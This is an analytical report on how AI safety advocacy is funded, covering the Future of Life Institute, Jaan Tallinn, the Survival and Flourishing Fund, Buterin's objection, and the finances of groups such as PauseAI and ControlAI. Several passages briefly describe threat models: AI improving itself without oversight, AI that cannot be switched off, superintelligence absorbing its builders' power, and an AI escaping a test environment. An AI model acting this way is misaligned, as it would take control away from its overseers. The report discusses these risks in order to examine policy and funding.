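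In March 2026, FLI and more than 40 other organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles for keeping humans in charge of AI. The other endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the consumer group Public Citizen. FLI then held the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day meeting in Washington that it says brought together more than 650 leaders and advocates.

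The Pro-Human AI Coalition is a separate organisation with more than 50 members. Aguirre and Frank McCourt, who founded the technology organisation Project Liberty, are two of its five co-founders. It lists FLI, Project Liberty, the Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and Mila on its steering committee. It plans to coordinate policy work, test campaign messages, design safer AI systems, work with countries other than the US and China, and create demand for better AI products.

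### Grants, signatures and membership

Membership in these alliances doesn't show whether FLI pays a group, because a group can sign a declaration simply because it agrees with the text, without receiving anything from the organisers, and FLI can pay a group that never signs. The table compares the grants found so far with the organisations whose logos appear on the Declaration's page.

| Group | Grant from FLI | Logo on the Declaration's page |
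|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | None found | Yes |
| PauseAI Global | None found | "Pause AI" |
| PauseAI US | $200,000 | "Pause AI" |
| The Midas Project | None found | No |
| Encode | $250,000 | No |
| Institute for Family Studies | $550,000 | Yes |
| Organized Intelligence | Yes, amount not found | Yes |
| Economic Security Project | Yes, amount not found | Yes |

ControlAI's signature shows that it supports the Declaration but does not show that FLI funds it. The "Pause AI" logo does not make clear which of the two organisations signed. Even if PauseAI US signed, the evidence that FLI funds it is the grant record.

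Only four of the 41 other organisations with logos on the page are known to have received FLI grants, if PauseAI US is one of them. The true number could be higher, since many of FLI's grants are unidentified. But the list includes large unions and long-established pressure groups with their own members and donors, so FLI's money probably does not explain most of the signatures.

FLI sometimes funds an organisation and also issues a joint statement with it. In 2024 it gave The Elders money for a project on "long-view leadership", and the two organisations issued an open letter asking world leaders to deal with climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. This is good evidence of a close working relationship, but it does not show that The Elders signed because of the grant.

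Coalition membership is a third kind of connection. The Center for AI and Digital Policy belongs to the Pro-Human AI Coalition and signed the Declaration, but has no known FLI grant. FLI's seat on the steering committee gives it influence over the coalition's plans, but is not evidence that it pays the members. Mila, which also has a seat, received a large grant in 2024, but it came through SFF.

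## What the funders say they are betting on, and Buterin's objection

Jaan Tallinn wants AI companies to stop training more powerful models. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expects "extinction in the next few years" unless people keep AI under control (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). FLI, where he is a director, has a more detailed plan, which would cap the computing power used for AI. Both count on public pressure to make governments act. Vitalik Buterin, whose 2021 gift still pays for most of FLI's work, thinks this kind of campaigning could backfire.

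### Tallinn's call for a moratorium

In the BBC interview, Tallinn argues that AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, so its abilities grow exponentially, and "that process needs to stop". International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026) connects this to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop more capable successors without human oversight. According to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026), people could keep using today's models during a moratorium while they prepare more cautiously for the next steps.

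These news reports do not cover how long the moratorium would last, who would enforce it or what would end it. FLI's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence makes broad scientific agreement and strong public support conditions for lifting its proposed ban. Tallinn may have the same conditions in mind, but that is an inference.

He explained the underlying worry at greater length in an April 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu for the podcast *Manifold*. He fears "self-sustaining AI", which could build its own infrastructure and improve itself without people. He asked listeners to imagine an AI company that automates one job after another until it replaces its chief executive. The company would still develop AI, but nobody could easily switch it off. If much of the economy went the same way, data centres could eventually outbid farms for land.

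Tallinn says he does not know how events will unfold, and he avoids giving a probability of catastrophe because he does not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. He did offer one guess, that humanity would be about "80% doomed" in a world where he gave up working on the problem.

Tallinn's grantmaking priorities are broader than a moratorium. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses his published priorities to guide its evaluators, who may also support work outside them. Its 2026 calls for applications include the Freedom and Fairness Tracks and a round on human self-enhancement, which SFF presents as another way for people to keep up with AI. SFF's organisers wrote these calls, so the calls show what Tallinn is willing to fund but not how he ranks it.

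### How his strategy changed

Tallinn's main concern has changed less than the audience he tries to persuade. He met the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009, after reading his essays, and decided that AI risk would be the world's most important topic. He told Hsu that he at first supported a few niche groups and tried to make the subject respectable in universities. He then spent some years trying to persuade legislators, partly through FLI.

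Tallinn was considering limits on computing power well before ChatGPT. Palladium's interview with him was titled *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power* (2019). The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), from the month before Buterin's gift, covered international coordination and the incentives behind it, among other topics.

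The 2023 open letter asked companies to pause for six months. Tallinn says FLI chose a deadline partly to make it obvious that no pause could happen without government intervention. If so, the letter could do some good even if companies ignored it, as they largely did. But he gave this explanation three years later, and he also says FLI wanted to give society time to react to GPT-4.

By April 2026 he thought the work with legislators "hasn't gone far with this US administration". He said his strategy was shifting towards popular demand for rules, which would make it easier for politicians to act. This fits FLI's large advertising campaign, which had started two months earlier.

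His examples of progress have changed too. In April he praised Anthropic for delaying the release of its Mythos model, and called the delay the first serious counterexample to his view that companies will not regulate themselves. In December he pointed instead to the Trump administration's decision to block the release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

### Aguirre's plan for closing the gates

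Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, wants to "close the gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his long essay, he proposes four measures:

1. Developers would measure and report the computing power behind their large models. Reporting would start at 10^25 operations in total, or 10^18 operations per second.
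2. Governments would set hard caps, initially at 10^27 operations in total and 10^20 per second. Both are a hundred times the reporting threshold.
3. Developers would face strict liability for the most dangerous systems, which means they could have to pay for harm even if nobody proved that they had been careless. Courts could also order them to stop dangerous work.
4. Regulators would license AI systems in tiers. Developers of the most capable systems would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety and control before building them.

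The caps are mainly meant to prevent superintelligence, while liability and licensing deal with systems closer to human ability. Aguirre thinks the worst danger comes from combining high capability, generality (skill at many kinds of task) and autonomy. A system that lacks one of these could qualify for lighter rules.

He uses the same terms to describe the AI that companies could build instead. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant can be general and autonomous if its abilities are limited, and a very capable general system is less dangerous if it cannot do much on its own. FLI calls such systems "tools", in contrast to AI that replaces people. Tallinn has a similar idea of a good future, in which progress slows down a lot and people learn to use the AI they already have.

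Enforcement would rely on chips, which are expensive, hard to make and easier to count than software. A chip could be designed to work only in an approved location, connect only to approved chips, or stop after a set number of operations until a regulator renewed its permission. Aguirre thinks governments could verify the caps with the help of a handful of large firms, because so few companies make advanced chips.

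He admits the plan has several drawbacks. As chips get faster, a fixed cap would cover smaller and smaller computers. Better algorithms could force governments to lower the cap, or could make computing power a useless measure of danger. People would also object to the surveillance. He thinks the plan would at least provide more time.

The plan requires the US and China each to decide that it does not want superintelligence before they agree on how to check each other. Aguirre's later essay, *Control Inversion*, argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power from whoever built them instead of granting it. If that is true, a government has a selfish reason to stop, even if it cares nothing for its rivals' safety. But leaders who think their own country could stay in control would still have a reason to race.

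Aguirre starts by supposing that the desire to stop AGI is already "widespread and powerful". In a footnote, he says creating that desire will probably take either intense work by education and advocacy groups or a significant disaster caused by AI. Public campaigning therefore has to come first in the plan. The Future of Life Institute asks supporters to question AI companies about their safety scores, talk to friends and family, and sign up for alerts about when to act. It tells them that "we must stop the development of superhuman AI".

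### Bet 1: public concern can become law

Neither funder sets out its strategy as formal arguments, so the premises of this bet and the four after it are reconstructions. Tallinn comes closest to stating this one himself. The bet has four premises: people are uneasy about AI, campaigns can make them care enough that it affects how they vote, politicians will respond, and the resulting laws will restrict the most powerful systems.

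There is good evidence for the first premise, including FLI's poll on superintelligence. The second is less certain. Tallinn told Hsu that most people in the West will say AI is bad if asked about it, but will not mention AI if asked what is bad in the world. He thinks this has begun to change.

The last premise is the weakest, because people worry mostly about jobs and children, and politicians can respond to those worries without limiting model training. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. The attorneys general could win without restricting which models OpenAI trains.

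Tallinn is aware of this problem. He says campaigners should talk about what they are "actually worried about", and should not expect work on related problems to prevent extinction. FLI's advertisements, however, are about childhood and work. They may be a sensible way to get attention, but they do what Tallinn warns against unless FLI later persuades the same viewers to support limits on superintelligence.

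It would be strong evidence against the bet if legislators passed a series of popular laws on chatbots and jobs but none on frontier training, or if politicians who opposed limits lost no votes over it. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill that thousands of people had publicly supported. The 2026 election campaign was more encouraging for FLI, although donors' money is not the same as popular demand. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, had started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter, while funds that favour AI safety had become major spenders.

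### Bet 2: a broad coalition is stronger than an expert lobby

FLI has won support for the same declaration from unions, churches, conservatives and progressives. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which Aguirre co-founded, argues that no organisation can redirect AI development alone. The comparison with an expert lobby is an inference from how FLI spends its money.

The bet is that these groups bring voters and local contacts that AI researchers lack, and that support from both left and right keeps either party from dismissing the cause. Both are plausible. It also depends on the groups staying together once there is a specific bill to support, which is much more doubtful. An actors' union and a conservative church group can easily agree that humans should remain in charge of AI, but they might disagree about a new federal agency with the power to license software, and neither has an obvious reason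 to use its influence to support a cap of 10^27 operations.

The coalition would still need experts to write the details. The bet would look bad if members campaigned only for their own parts of the programme, such as actors' control over their voices, or if they split when a real limit on training came to a vote. A joint campaign for such a limit, with unions and churches using their own money and members, would be much better evidence for the bet than more signatures.

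### Bet 3: binding limits are better than voluntary commitments

Tallinn and Aguirre both argue openly that a company that slows down alone drops out of the race while its competitors continue, so even executives who fear the technology have a reason to go on. In their view, this means only a government can stop the companies, and only an agreement between governments can stop countries from racing each other.

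Anthropic held back Mythos without a law requiring it to, which is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. But a company gives up less by delaying a release than by halting training, because it keeps the model and can use it internally. More recently, all three leading US labs have said they would support the option of a global slowdown, according to Tim Fist, a speaker in a discussion published by the Center for Humane Technology. This fits Tallinn's argument quite well, because a company might welcome a rule that also binds its rivals while refusing to stop on its own.

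Writing a limit that catches the dangerous systems is harder. An Anthropic co-founder disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Tallinn's moratorium would have stopped all of the models released that year. Aguirre's initial cap, which is ten times higher than 10^26, would probably have allowed most of them, though his method of counting may differ from Anthropic's and governments could lower the cap.

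OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Dina reports that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that capping this measure alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that may be riskier.

The bet on computing limits would fail if algorithms improved so fast that regulators kept missing dangerous systems. The case against voluntary commitments would be much weaker if several companies stopped training without a law requiring it, even though stopping seriously hurt their business.

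Tallinn also hedges this bet. He has promised at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more in matching money, for a prize to get AI labs to inspect one another under independent supervision. The inspections would be voluntary and would look for security risks before a model's release, such as leaks from a lab or an AI system escaping a closed test environment.

### Bet 4: several rival groups are safer than one

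This bet is inferred mainly from SFF's design, which lets one enthusiastic evaluator fund a group that others consider useless. When Hsu's team asked Tallinn how to improve the AI safety field, he said that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that it is often unclear whether a project helps or does harm. If so, giving everything to the group that looks best today is risky, which would support the bet.

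For this to reduce risk, the groups must make different mistakes, and one group's failure must not damage the others. The second condition is less likely to hold. A legislator may not distinguish a protest group from a research institute with the same donor. If a PauseAI protest turned violent, for example, legislators could become less willing to listen to METR, although it only tests models. The groups also rely on many of the same evaluators, so their mistakes may be less independent than their disagreements suggest.

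Rival groups can also cancel each other out. If one tells Congress to halt AI development and another tells it to build faster under better rules, Congress may do nothing. The bet would look worse if officials began to cite such disagreements as a reason to wait, or if a scandal at one grantee reduced support for the others. SFF's Matching Pledges are a partial safeguard, since they encourage grantees to find other donors.

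### Bet 5: demonstrations and journalism move elites

Tallinn thinks many influential people dismiss AI as "some piece of nerd math" or an app on their phones. He wants them to see what it can do, and says AI companies do not prioritize such demonstrations. He even thinks OpenClaw, a publicly available AI agent, has been good on balance so far, because it makes existing risks visible. SFF's grants to Palisade Research and CivAI are consistent with this view.

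Other funders are making a similar bet on journalism. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for coverage of AI. The spending shows that the idea is popular among funders, but it doesn't show whether the idea works.

The argument is that leaders underestimate AI, that demonstrations or good reporting will correct them, and that they will then support limits. The last step is the easiest to doubt. A minister who sees an AI system break into a computer network may want to restrict such systems or to acquire one for the army. Information alone may also do little to persuade people who profit from AI. Tallinn himself quotes Upton Sinclair on how hard it is to explain something to a person whose job depends on not understanding it.

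The bet would look weak if officials responded to demonstrations by spending more on AI without asking for any limits. Tallinn has some evidence in its favour, since people outside the US began asking him about Mythos in April 2026, though asking questions is far short of agreeing to a treaty. He suspects that intense conviction among either elites or the public would be enough, so the overall strategy could still succeed if this bet failed.

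### Buterin's objection

In March 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from FLI's change of direction. When he gave FLI his tokens, it was concerned with many existential risks, including nuclear weapons, biotechnology and AI. He wrote that FLI had since moved towards cultural and political action to speed up AI regulation, because it expected AGI to arrive soon. He acknowledged FLI's concerns but worried that "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools" could easily have unintended results and provoke a backlash.

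His second worry was that AI safety could lose the trust of people around the world if they came to see it as a way for particular companies or countries to dominate the technology, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026), a news report on the website of a cryptocurrency exchange. Buterin would rather help society withstand dangerous events by funding open-source technology such as better cybersecurity, secure hardware and tools for detecting pandemics, none of which requires anyone to decide who may build AI.

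Aguirre's essay predates Buterin's post but answers much of this. He argues against preferring technology to politics because competition makes it very hard for any company or country to stop alone, which means governments have to intervene. He says they will not do so until enough people understand the danger, and that it may take a disaster to convince people if campaigners do not.

He answers the worry about central control by saying his plan's rules would apply only to a few companies and large clusters of chips. Regulators would see how much computing took place but would have no direct access to data or models, and anyone could inspect the monitoring software. He adds that the limits are compatible with decentralised AI, and that the US and China would have to accept them together, so neither could use them to get ahead.

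This addresses the concern about privacy better than the concern about power. Someone would still have to decide which chips could run and for how long, and a government could abuse that authority even if it never saw anyone's data. The two men disagree most clearly over secure hardware, which both want. Buterin sees it as a way to make society more resilient, while in Aguirre's plan similar technology would also let a regulator switch off a model by withholding permission. Buterin's alternative has a gap too. Good cybersecurity and pandemic detection could make many attacks less harmful, but they would not stop a company from building a system it could not control.

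Buterin's description of FLI's change of direction is largely correct. FLI still lists biotechnology and nuclear weapons among its focus areas, but in December 2026 all four recent projects on its home page were about AI, and three were public campaigns or events. His prediction of a backlash is harder to judge. Leading the Future shows that rich opponents of regulation will also spend heavily on politics, but they had commercial reasons to do so whatever FLI did.

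### How closely the spending matches the statements

FLI's practice largely matches its stated aim. It says the public must help stop superhuman AI, and it pays for advertisements, petitions, alliances and community organising. The main mismatch is that the advertisements mention neither superintelligence nor the caps in Aguirre's plan.

The match is much looser for Tallinn. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, about $1.06 million of his money, roughly 3% of his share of the round, was for PauseAI's global and German organisations, which campaign for a halt. He put twice as much into METR, whose tests are useful whether or not training continues, and $826,000 into the Centre for the Governance of AI. He also supported the Foundation for American Innovation, which does not campaign for a halt, and the Institute for Family Studies, which FLI also funds.

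The same list includes work on some of the defensive technology that Buterin prefers. Six groups working on secure hardware, computer security or biosecurity, including SecureBio and TamperSec, were due about $4.2 million in total. Tallinn provided about $0.8 million of that, and Dustin Moskovitz the rest.

The spread may partly reflect the choices of outside evaluators, who propose most of the grants. Tallinn may also value groups that would be useful if a moratorium never comes. Timing may matter too, because applications were due by April 2026 and SFF planned to announce the results in September, before the BBC interview. The prize for inspections is a clearer sign of his own judgment. Even without the matching money, he promised it nearly five times as much as he gave PauseAI in that round. The prize would help make AI development safer while it continues, whereas his moratorium would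 stop further training.

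## What campaign groups report about their funding

PauseAI's global organisation says it did all its work in its first three years on less than $600,000. In a single round in 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended giving it two and a half times that amount. Other campaign groups disclose less about their funding, and much of what they do disclose appears in fundraising appeals.

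### Six groups and their donors

The table combines the groups' own figures with known grants from FLI and SFF. "Unknown" means no figure has been found, not that the amount is zero.

| Group | Budget | From FLI | From Tallinn or SFF | Other named donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | Under $600,000 over three years | None found | $1,497,000 recommended in 2026, about $1,017,000 of it from Tallinn | Dustin Moskovitz (through SFF), Greg Colbourn |
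| PauseAI US | $288,319 in revenue in 2024 | $200,000 | Speculation Grants, amount unknown | Manifund, Greg Colbourn |
| ControlAI | Unknown | None found | None found | Unknown |
| Encode | Unknown | $250,000 | $50,000 in 2024, $516,000 in 2025 | Heising-Simons Foundation, Archewell Foundation and others |
| The Midas Project | Unknown | None found | $31,000 in 2024 | Unknown |
| StopAI | Unknown | None found | None found | Unknown |

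No group here has both a known budget and a complete donor list for the same year, so it's impossible to calculate exactly how much any of them depends on FLI or Tallinn.

Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI* puts donations to PauseAI Global's Dutch foundation at €715,000 (more than $800,000) up to December 2025. That is higher than the $600,000 PauseAI reports, perhaps because it had not yet spent everything it raised. If PauseAI Global receives the full grant SFF recommended, a rough estimate is that the grant will be nearly two-thirds of all the money it is known to have raised, and Tallinn's part alone will be over 40%. These shares leave out other gifts in 2026.

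The timing of the grant also mattered, because PauseAI Global had told supporters that its money would last only until October 2026, and SFF planned to announce its results in September.

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, recalls in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that she left her previous job to organise full-time after receiving gifts of about $400 to $10,000 from people who did not need a tax deduction. She also had a grant from Lightspeed Grants. SFF counted Lightspeed's grants in its 2023 total, so Tallinn's money probably helped her get started.

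In November 2024 Elmore wrote that PauseAI US had received several Speculation Grants from SFF but nothing in the main round, and was fully funded only until the end of the year. SFF's lists of main-round grants do not show that PauseAI US had applied. At least one Speculator thought it worth funding, but no Recommender valued it enough to fund it.

Elmore then appealed to the public through Manifund, an online platform for funding projects. Grantable lists a $100,000 grant in 2024 from Manifund's parent charity to support PauseAI US until mid-2025. FLI's later $200,000 grant equaled 69% of the group's 2024 revenue, although the group may spend it over more than one year.

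Individual donors can matter as much as institutions at this scale. Colbourn reports in *Greg Colbourn's Shortform* that he gave a total of $180,000 to PauseAI's US and global organisations, nearly as much as FLI's grant to PauseAI US.

Encode names a wider range of funders. Its *Donate* page lists SFF and FLI alongside the Heising-Simons Foundation, Prince Harry and Meghan's Archewell Foundation, a youth technology fund and two other charities. The page gives no amounts, so SFF and FLI could account for most of Encode's money or a small part of it.

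ControlAI operates as a non-profit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, according to its *About Us*. Its current budget is unknown. PulseAugur's *ControlAI seeks $50M yearly budget to ban superintelligent AI development* summarises a post by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, who thinks $50 million a year would significantly improve the chances of a ban within the next few years. That sum is more than FLI's total spending in 2025, and more than five times what SFF recommended for all the groups in the strict count from 2024 to 2026.

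### The claim that grassroots work is underfunded

In a November 2026 roundup, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) described grassroots groups, both 501(c)(3)s and 501(c)(4)s, as "very underfunded" compared with other AI safety work. Vael Gates, who compiled the roundup with help from an anonymous co-author, founded one such group, Humans in Control, and used to campaign full-time. The groups wrote most of the summaries themselves, and nobody checked them independently.

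Gates argues that the window for slowing down AI is probably short, so groups need money within weeks, not months. Gates also thinks a shortage of money can give groups a "scarcity mindset", in which they stop attempting ambitious projects even when they could succeed. But Gates points out that it takes time to move money and turn it into results. This is a good reason to fund groups early, but also a reason to doubt that a small group could use a sudden windfall well. PauseAI Global will be a test, because its SFF grant is more than seven times its previous average annual spending.

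The claim that these groups get less money than other parts of the field is easy to support. Epoch AI studies trends in AI and does not organise protests. Its *Our funding* lists a single grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, nearly 38 times what PauseAI Global says it had available over three years.

It is much harder to show that the next dollar would do more good at a protest group than at a research group, because a funder who thinks protests do little would expect the same gap in funding.

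An older PauseAI plan describes what the group would do with three levels of funding. With €200,000, it would hire people for social media, video and web design. With €600,000, it would add directors for campaigns, press and policy. With more than €1.2 million, it would also pay for more work by national groups and hire a public relations agency. PauseAI had about €90,000 in the bank at the time. Because a group can always write a larger plan, this one shows what PauseAI wanted to buy but not how much money it needed.

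Groups seeking money have a reason to stress how little they have, and groups content with their funders rarely write about their funding, so a collection of appeals will make the field look poorer than it is. A roundup of active groups has the opposite bias, because it leaves out those that closed for lack of money.

One argument for funding 501(c)(4)s is that the largest AI safety group of this kind spent only $310,000 on federal lobbying in 2025, while the AI industry spent more than $100 million. But 501(c)(4)s tied to election spending can clearly raise money. By June 2026 Public First Action, one such group, said it had raised $80 million, and Axios reports that $20 million of this came from Anthropic. This does not help a volunteer group that organises marches.

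### Why large funders may avoid protest groups

Elmore writes that PauseAI US is "excluded from many common charitable funding sources" because it is a political organisation. The law only partly explains this exclusion. Charitable foundations can fund PauseAI US because it is a 501(c)(3), and a march with a general message about AI would not normally count as lobbying.

Legal limits are a bigger obstacle for ControlAI's US arm, because many foundations and donor-advised funds avoid 501(c)(4)s. A large funder can still support such groups. According to a guide quoted in *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (Eevee, 2025), Coefficient Giving made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation for both its 501(c)(3) and its 501(c)(4) work. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies for AI rules in Washington and is not a protest group, so a funder that objects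 to protest must have a reason other than legal form.

For individual donors, the main legal difference between giving to a charity and giving to a 501(c)(4) is that only the gift to the charity is tax-deductible. Someone who pays tax at 35% and gives $10,000 to a charity gets $3,500 back through the deduction, so the gift costs $6,500. Some people in the field advise such donors to give $6,500 to a 501(c)(4) instead. The recipient gets less for the same cost to the donor, but each dollar may achieve more because so few others can easily give it. A donor whose money is already in a donor-advised fund does not have this choice.

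There is better evidence that donors worry about their reputation. PauseAI UK says much of the funding available to it comes on condition that the donor is not named publicly. Its director says that some donors also support think tanks that do not want to be associated with grassroots campaigns, and that others work for AI companies and fear retaliation, or support political candidates whom the industry's campaign funds might target. This account is fairly convincing because PauseAI UK finds the situation embarrassing and would prefer to publish all its donations.

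Because PauseAI Global and PauseAI US share a name, a funder that supports one may also have to answer for the other. When PauseAI Global appealed for money in 2026, one reader objected that it had barely mentioned the controversies around PauseAI US. PauseAI Global replied that the two have different leaders and that it would say more about their history later.

Funders also doubt that protest works. PauseAI Global has published its answers to what it considers the strongest objections:

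- To the objection that public opinion has little effect on AI policy, it answers that politicians often agree in private but cannot afford to act without organised voters behind them. It cites Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with its position at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support.
- To the objection that nobody can build a large movement in time, it points to its groups in more than 15 countries and a London protest with 300 participants, which it calls the largest AI safety protest so far.
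- To the objection that a mass movement could become polarised or turn against AI in general, it says it has designed its structure to prevent this.
- To the objection that a pause is unachievable, it answers that the same organised voters would help any serious safety policy.

The fourth answer is the strongest because it gives even a funder who opposes a pause a reason to fund the movement. The first depends on what politicians do once they have public support, and Bricmont's request shows only what one politician wanted. As for the third, PauseAI can control what its chapters say but not how opponents portray them.

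FLI and Tallinn have published little about why they reject particular protest groups. SFF gives feedback only to applicants it recommends, so Elmore's group would not have received an explanation in 2024. FLI's preference for professional organisers would have disadvantaged an informal volunteer group in its movement-building programme. Buterin's fear of a backlash is the clearest objection in principle, but he was criticising FLI's political campaigning in general.

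The Center for AI Policy shows how hard it is to tell whether a funder doubts advocacy in general or one organisation in particular. It lobbied Congress and closed in 2025, a year after SFF recommended money for it. Its defenders say funders hold advocacy to too high a standard and prefer research, but they also admit that it made hiring mistakes. Outsiders could not easily check whether its lobbyists were persuading congressional staff or annoying them, whereas a research group produces papers that an evaluator can read.

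### The statement against Anthropic

The question of whom campaign groups can risk offending became public in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety organised the MisAnthropic Statement shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale. The statement accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public while racing to build self-improving AI. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) calls the signatories a "rare coalition". Constantin (2026), in *Not a safe AI company*, reports that they include the founder of the movement for faster AI development, known online as Beff Jezos.

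Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, said that some groups privately supported the statement but feared that signing would harm their relationships or future funding. He is in a good position to know, since his organisation was collecting the signatures. But he also has an interest in making support look wider than the list of names, and outsiders cannot check his claim without knowing which groups he meant. A group that stayed silent out of fear could not confirm this publicly without taking the risk it had avoided. Some groups that did not sign may simply have disagreed with the wording.

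Many campaign groups did sign. *The MisAnthropic Statement* lists the heads of PauseAI Global, PauseAI US, ControlAI and The Midas Project. The fear seems unlikely to concern FLI, because Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and FLI's head of government affairs signed too. A group that depended on FLI might have felt more pressure to sign than to refuse.

Tallinn is a more plausible source of worry. He owns shares in Anthropic, and he is not among the signatories shown on the statement's website. But he is on the board of the Center for AI Safety, and he has called for an end to training more powerful models, including Anthropic's. PauseAI Global's chief executive signed about two months after SFF was due to announce its $1.5 million recommendation. Either the chief executive did not expect Tallinn to punish the group, or he thought the statement was worth the risk. SFF's evaluators could still hold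 a signature against a group without Tallinn's knowledge, though nothing shows that they have.

Moskovitz and Coefficient Giving matter to more groups because they have more money. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth invested in AI. That could give either a financial reason to dislike attacks on AI companies, but it does not show that either has acted on that reason. Moskovitz also helped fund PauseAI Global.

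The words "future funding" best fit Anthropic's staff, who own shares that they can sell after the company's listing. Many people in AI safety expect some of them to give the money away. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes the field's next wave of funding as dependent on stock-market listings by AI companies. A group that hoped for these gifts would have had good reason not to call Anthropic unsafe in the same week. Anthropic itself is another possible donor, as its $20 million for Public First Action shows. Hendrycks may not have had a single donor in mind, and different groups may have feared offending different donors.

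### Attempts to depend less on a few donors

For groups that want to stop AI development, money from people with AI investments carries an additional risk, because a government-imposed pause would probably lower the value of AI companies and leave their shareholders with less to give. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter cited a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude and guessed that the true figure was higher. Another suggested that money might matter less after a crash. Some organisers disagree, because they want groups to have money ready when AI companies are weak and easier to pressure.

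Small donations, the oldest alternative, allowed Elmore to start organising. PauseAI UK raised about £13,000 in two months from individual donors and community members. At that rate it would raise £78,000 a year, enough for one or two modest salaries. This is good evidence that small donations can keep a national group going, but not that they could pay for a campaign on the scale ControlAI wants.

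In December 2025, PauseAI set out to raise €21,000, enough to pay ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026. Some of its donors promised to match other people's gifts until Christmas. The donor wall on PauseAI's donation page has 15 entries, but the campaign encouraged large donors to use bank transfers, so the wall does not show whether PauseAI reached its target. The target was about 1.6% of the amount SFF later recommended.

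A four-person board of long-standing PauseAI members must approve large gifts to PauseAI UK. Anyone who gives more than £10,000 must disclose where the money came from, whether they are acting for someone else, and any major financial interests in AI. One worry is that an investor in one AI company might pay the group to target a competitor. The group promises to return a gift if the donor tries to influence its strategy. But the public still has to trust the board, because it never learns who the anonymous donors are. Their anonymity may not last, since OpenAI has already used subpoenas to ask some of its critics about their funding.

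Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of frontier AI companies. It accepts donations from those companies' ordinary employees, and says it has received some from employees of every frontier company. The rule therefore allows donations from people with a large financial stake in the companies, such as early employees, who may own shares worth millions of dollars.

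Even a group that wants to halt AI development can find it hard to avoid the AI industry. PauseAI's older plan lists among its achievements a Google Ads grant worth $10,000 a month, which it sought to reach more people. Used in full for a year, the grant would have provided $120,000 worth of advertising, more than PauseAI then had in the bank.

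## Critics' investigations and the question of conflicts of interest

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that a few rich donors have bought the appearance of a public movement. In October 2026, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, published a map of the funding for groups concerned with existential risk. She put the total at about $2.88 billion and traced 71% of it to Coefficient Giving. Other critics worry more about what the donors own than about how much they give. Tallinn holds Anthropic shares reportedly worth about $18 billion and also funds groups that test, rate and criticise AI companies.

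### What the totals add together

Coefficient's 71% comes to about $2.04 billion, which leaves about $840 million for everyone else, including FLI and SFF. Coefficient's reported AI spending is for research, security and training, so the total is a poor guide to spending on campaigns.

SFF can account for only a small part of the $2.88 billion. Its main rounds from 2024 to 2026 total $116 million, or 4%. Moskovitz provided about $29 million of SFF's total, and his family's foundation also supplies most of Coefficient's money, so a tally has to avoid counting him under both SFF and Coefficient.

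FLI's share of the field's funding depends on how one values Buterin's 2021 gift. In an earlier post on X, saved on the bookmarks page *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt corrected two summaries that had put the field's funding at $500 million and $883 million. She added $665 million for FLI to each, for totals of about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. But $665 million was the paper value of the tokens, and FLI lost roughly 40% of it in 2021 and 2022 before it could spend the money.

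Transfers between related charities cause a different problem, because the same money can be counted more than once. In 2022 FLI set up the Lightcone Foundation with a $162.6 million grant. Adding that grant to Buterin's gift gives about $828 million, although the grant brought no new money into the field. Lightcone later sent some of the money back to FLI, which used it to make grants. The $1.95 million that the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI received from FLI in 2025 could therefore be counted four times, as part of Buterin's gift, FLI's grant to Lightcone, Lightcone's grant to FLI, and FLI's grant to the association.

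This mistake is easy to make when using grants databases. Kindora lists FLI's annual giving as $207.1 million and its total expenses as $17.4 million on the same page. The giving figure probably includes FLI's 2022 grants to Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation.

Money is more likely to be counted twice when donors give it through a platform. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide to the field's donors, lists Tallinn and Moskovitz among the first funders of Lightcone Commons, Oliver Habryka's grantmaking platform. A grant from Lightcone Commons could appear once under the platform's name and again under its funders' names. SFF's 2023 total had a similar overlap because it included Lightspeed's grants.

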